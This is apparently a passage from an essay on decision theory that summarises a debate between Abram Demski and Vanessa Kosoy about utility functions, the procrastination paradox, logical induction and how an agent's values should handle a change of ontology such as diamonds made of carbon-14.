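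Demski finds it hard to believe that people have a utility function, even approximately, and much easier to believe that they have expectations about propositions. One commenter said the older theory fits better because he judges an action by thinking about possible outcomes, how likely they are and how good they are. Another said he only tries to picture what an action would lead to, without separately evaluating it.

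Another objection was that valuing an action by supposing that it happens seems to build in evidential decision theory, which refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging. Demski agreed but noted that James Joyce, a prominent defender of causal decision theory, also favours the framework. Whether an agent pays depends on which events it compares. It refuses if it compares "Omega asks and I pay" with "Omega asks and I refuse", and pays if it compares "my policy is to pay" with "my policy is to refuse". Comparing policies requires a probability and a value for the side of the coin that didn't come up, so an updateless agent has to weigh that possibility even without a list of worlds.

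### The procrastination paradox

Demski's main argument against the third assumption, that utility is computable, is a version of the procrastination paradox. An agent gets 10 units of utility if it presses a button on any day, and −10 if it never does. Waiting one more day always seems harmless, but the agent gets the worst result if it keeps waiting forever.

One can write each world as an endless string of digits, with a 1 for the day the agent presses the button and a 0 for every other day. A utility function is computable if a program can read a world's digits and, for any margin of error, print a number within that margin of the correct utility and stop. No program can do this for the button's utility function. Given the string of all zeros, whose utility is −10, the program would have to stop after some number of digits, say 1,000, and print a number close to −10. But a world in which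 the agent presses the button on day 1,001 has the same first 1,000 digits, so the program would print the same number for that world, where the correct utility is 10.

An agent that values events can avoid this calculation by giving a probability to the event "I press the button some day". Demski suggests one half for never pressing it and 2^−(t+1) for pressing it on day t, which gives a quarter for day 1, an eighth for day 2, and so on. The expected utility then falls as the days go by:

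| Days without pressing | Probability of ever pressing | Expected utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | −3.3 |
| 2 | 1/5 | −6 |
| 5 | 1/33 | −9.4 |
| 10 | 1/1,025 | −9.98 |

Every number in the table is easy to compute, although the utility of a complete world isn't. The agent presses the button immediately because that is worth 10.

A commenter thought Demski had made the problem hard by choosing a bad description of the world, since the utility function is trivial if there are only two possible worlds, "pressed" and "never pressed". Demski replied that an agent can see whether it has pressed the button today but not whether it ever will, so two worlds are too few to represent what it perceives. An extra digit at the front of each string could also show whether the agent ever presses the button, but then some strings, such as a 1 followed by endless zeros, would describe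 no world.

Other commenters disputed the assumption that utility has to be computable. One imagined a computer that runs an arbitrary program and gives a reward if the program ever stops. Someone could reasonably want the reward, although no method can determine in every case whether a program will stop. The commenter thought people may want things their brains can judge only approximately. This reply is persuasive, and it weakens Demski's case against utility functions, because one can define utility on complete worlds without making it computable. Demski later said he had combined three separate points into a false dichotomy for illustration. He still thinks his framework is broader for agents that have to compute their values. One can turn any ordinary probability distribution and utility function into values for events, but a computable set of values for events may not correspond to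 any computable utility function on worlds.

Demski's own position relies on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that haven't yet been proved or refuted. It works like a market in which traders bet on statements, and it requires only that no simple betting strategy can exploit the prices too easily. Demski would add shares in utility to this market. Even if these shares never pay out, their prices settle at some level, as the prices of collectors' items do, and the market makes the agent's values increasingly consistent.

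Consistent values don't guarantee that the agent will press the button. If waiting has some benefit, the agent could wait forever while always expecting to stop. Demski compares its belief that it will stop to a belief in nonstandard numbers, which are larger than every ordinary whole number but don't contradict the usual axioms of arithmetic. He says that people who built such a system might object strongly to what it did, and he hoped to find a way to correct such mistakes through feedback.

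### Kosoy's replies

Vanessa Kosoy doubted that replacing worlds with events removes the difficulty with computation. Suppose someone picks a program at random, and the agent presses the button on day n if the program stops after n steps. One can easily simulate each day. But the probability that the agent ever presses the button is the probability that a random program stops, known as Chaitin's constant, and no algorithm can compute it. The event therefore has no computable value either. Demski's table avoids this only because he chose convenient probabilities. Logical induction would still produce estimates, but Kosoy wasn't convinced that it solves the problem.

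She also found utility functions like the one for the button strange and poorly motivated. They are discontinuous: two histories can agree for arbitrarily long and still differ greatly in utility. With such functions, there may be no best policy. Suppose pressing the button on day t is worth 10 − 10/t, and never pressing it is worth −10. Day 100 is worth 9.9 and day 1,000 is worth 9.99, so whichever day the agent picks, a later one is better. Demski replied that an agent could aim to limit its losses instead of finding the best policy. Pressing on day 100, for instance, is worth at most 0.1 less than any other plan. He admitted, though, that such limits are harder to establish for utilities than for beliefs.

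People may still have discontinuous preferences. A participant in the discussion of *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* thought that a continuous utility function, such as one that discounts the future, would probably make it possible to prove that an agent acts optimally. The participant then asked whether a wonderful civilisation that eventually dies out could ever last long enough to be almost as good as one that exists indefinitely. Someone who answers no has discontinuous preferences. So does anyone who accepts Kosoy's own 2015 formula for valuing lifespans, since it gives endless life a bonus that no finite life can approach, and you can't tell from any finite stretch of a life that it is endless. Discontinuous preferences are inconvenient, but that doesn't show that nobody should have them.

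Kosoy's other reply concerns the first assumption of reductive utility, that worlds are complete physical descriptions. She agreed that an agent shouldn't have to begin with microscopic physics, but saw no need to give up utility functions, because one can define utility on a large-scale description of the universe. The agent later learns a finer model of how the large-scale objects behave, and this model can contain particles that do not appear in the utility function.

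Demski worried that such an agent would have no idea how likely the microscopic possibilities were and would have to prepare for the worst. If people had reasoned like this from intuitive physics, they might have feared that any experiment under unusual conditions could destroy the world. Kosoy answered, and Demski accepted, that the agent's starting beliefs already include many finer models, each with a weight, so it isn't completely ignorant about the details.

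He then asked what happens if people value beautiful things whether or not anyone observes them, since it isn't clear which large-scale objects such a value concerns. Kosoy said she could make sense of valuing wild nature, or wanting certain computations to have results with a property one might call beauty. Beyond that, she didn't know what it meant for a "thing" to "exist", and she asked for an example as simple as a diamond maximiser.

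### Old concepts and new distinctions

Demski's approach does prevent one kind of ontological crisis. When an agent that values the event "this box contains a diamond" learns about nuclei, it can keep that event and add new ones about protons and neutrons, much as people keep their everyday model of the world after learning physics. Kosoy's large-scale utility function has the same advantage.

The new events still need values, and Demski's rule for averaging only weakly constrains the values of the ones that matter most, which are rare events that a powerful agent can make common. Suppose the agent values a diamond at 10, then learns that some diamonds could consist of carbon-14 and thinks that one in a million does. If it values a carbon-14 diamond at 0, an ordinary one must be worth 10.00001. If it values a carbon-14 diamond at 1,000, an ordinary one must be worth about 9.999. Both valuations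 are consistent with the rule and hardly differ for the diamonds the agent normally meets. But an agent that can make carbon-14 out of the nitrogen in the air would behave very differently under each.

In a later review of Demski's essay, Kosoy thought that the framework offered at most a hint of how to handle changes of ontology. A full solution would have to specify the language of the agent's propositions and explain how observations change their values. She thought that infra-Bayesian physicalism already offered a solution that keeps utility functions, although it has trouble with bad experiences.

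All three approaches therefore move the translation problem into the agent's concepts. Nesov's agent needs an axiom that determines whether carbon-14 counts as diamond, Demski's needs a value for the new event, and Kosoy's needs a large-scale model that already covers the case. An updateless agent can't postpone the question until it discovers carbon-14, unless it then revises its starting point, as the open-minded agent does.
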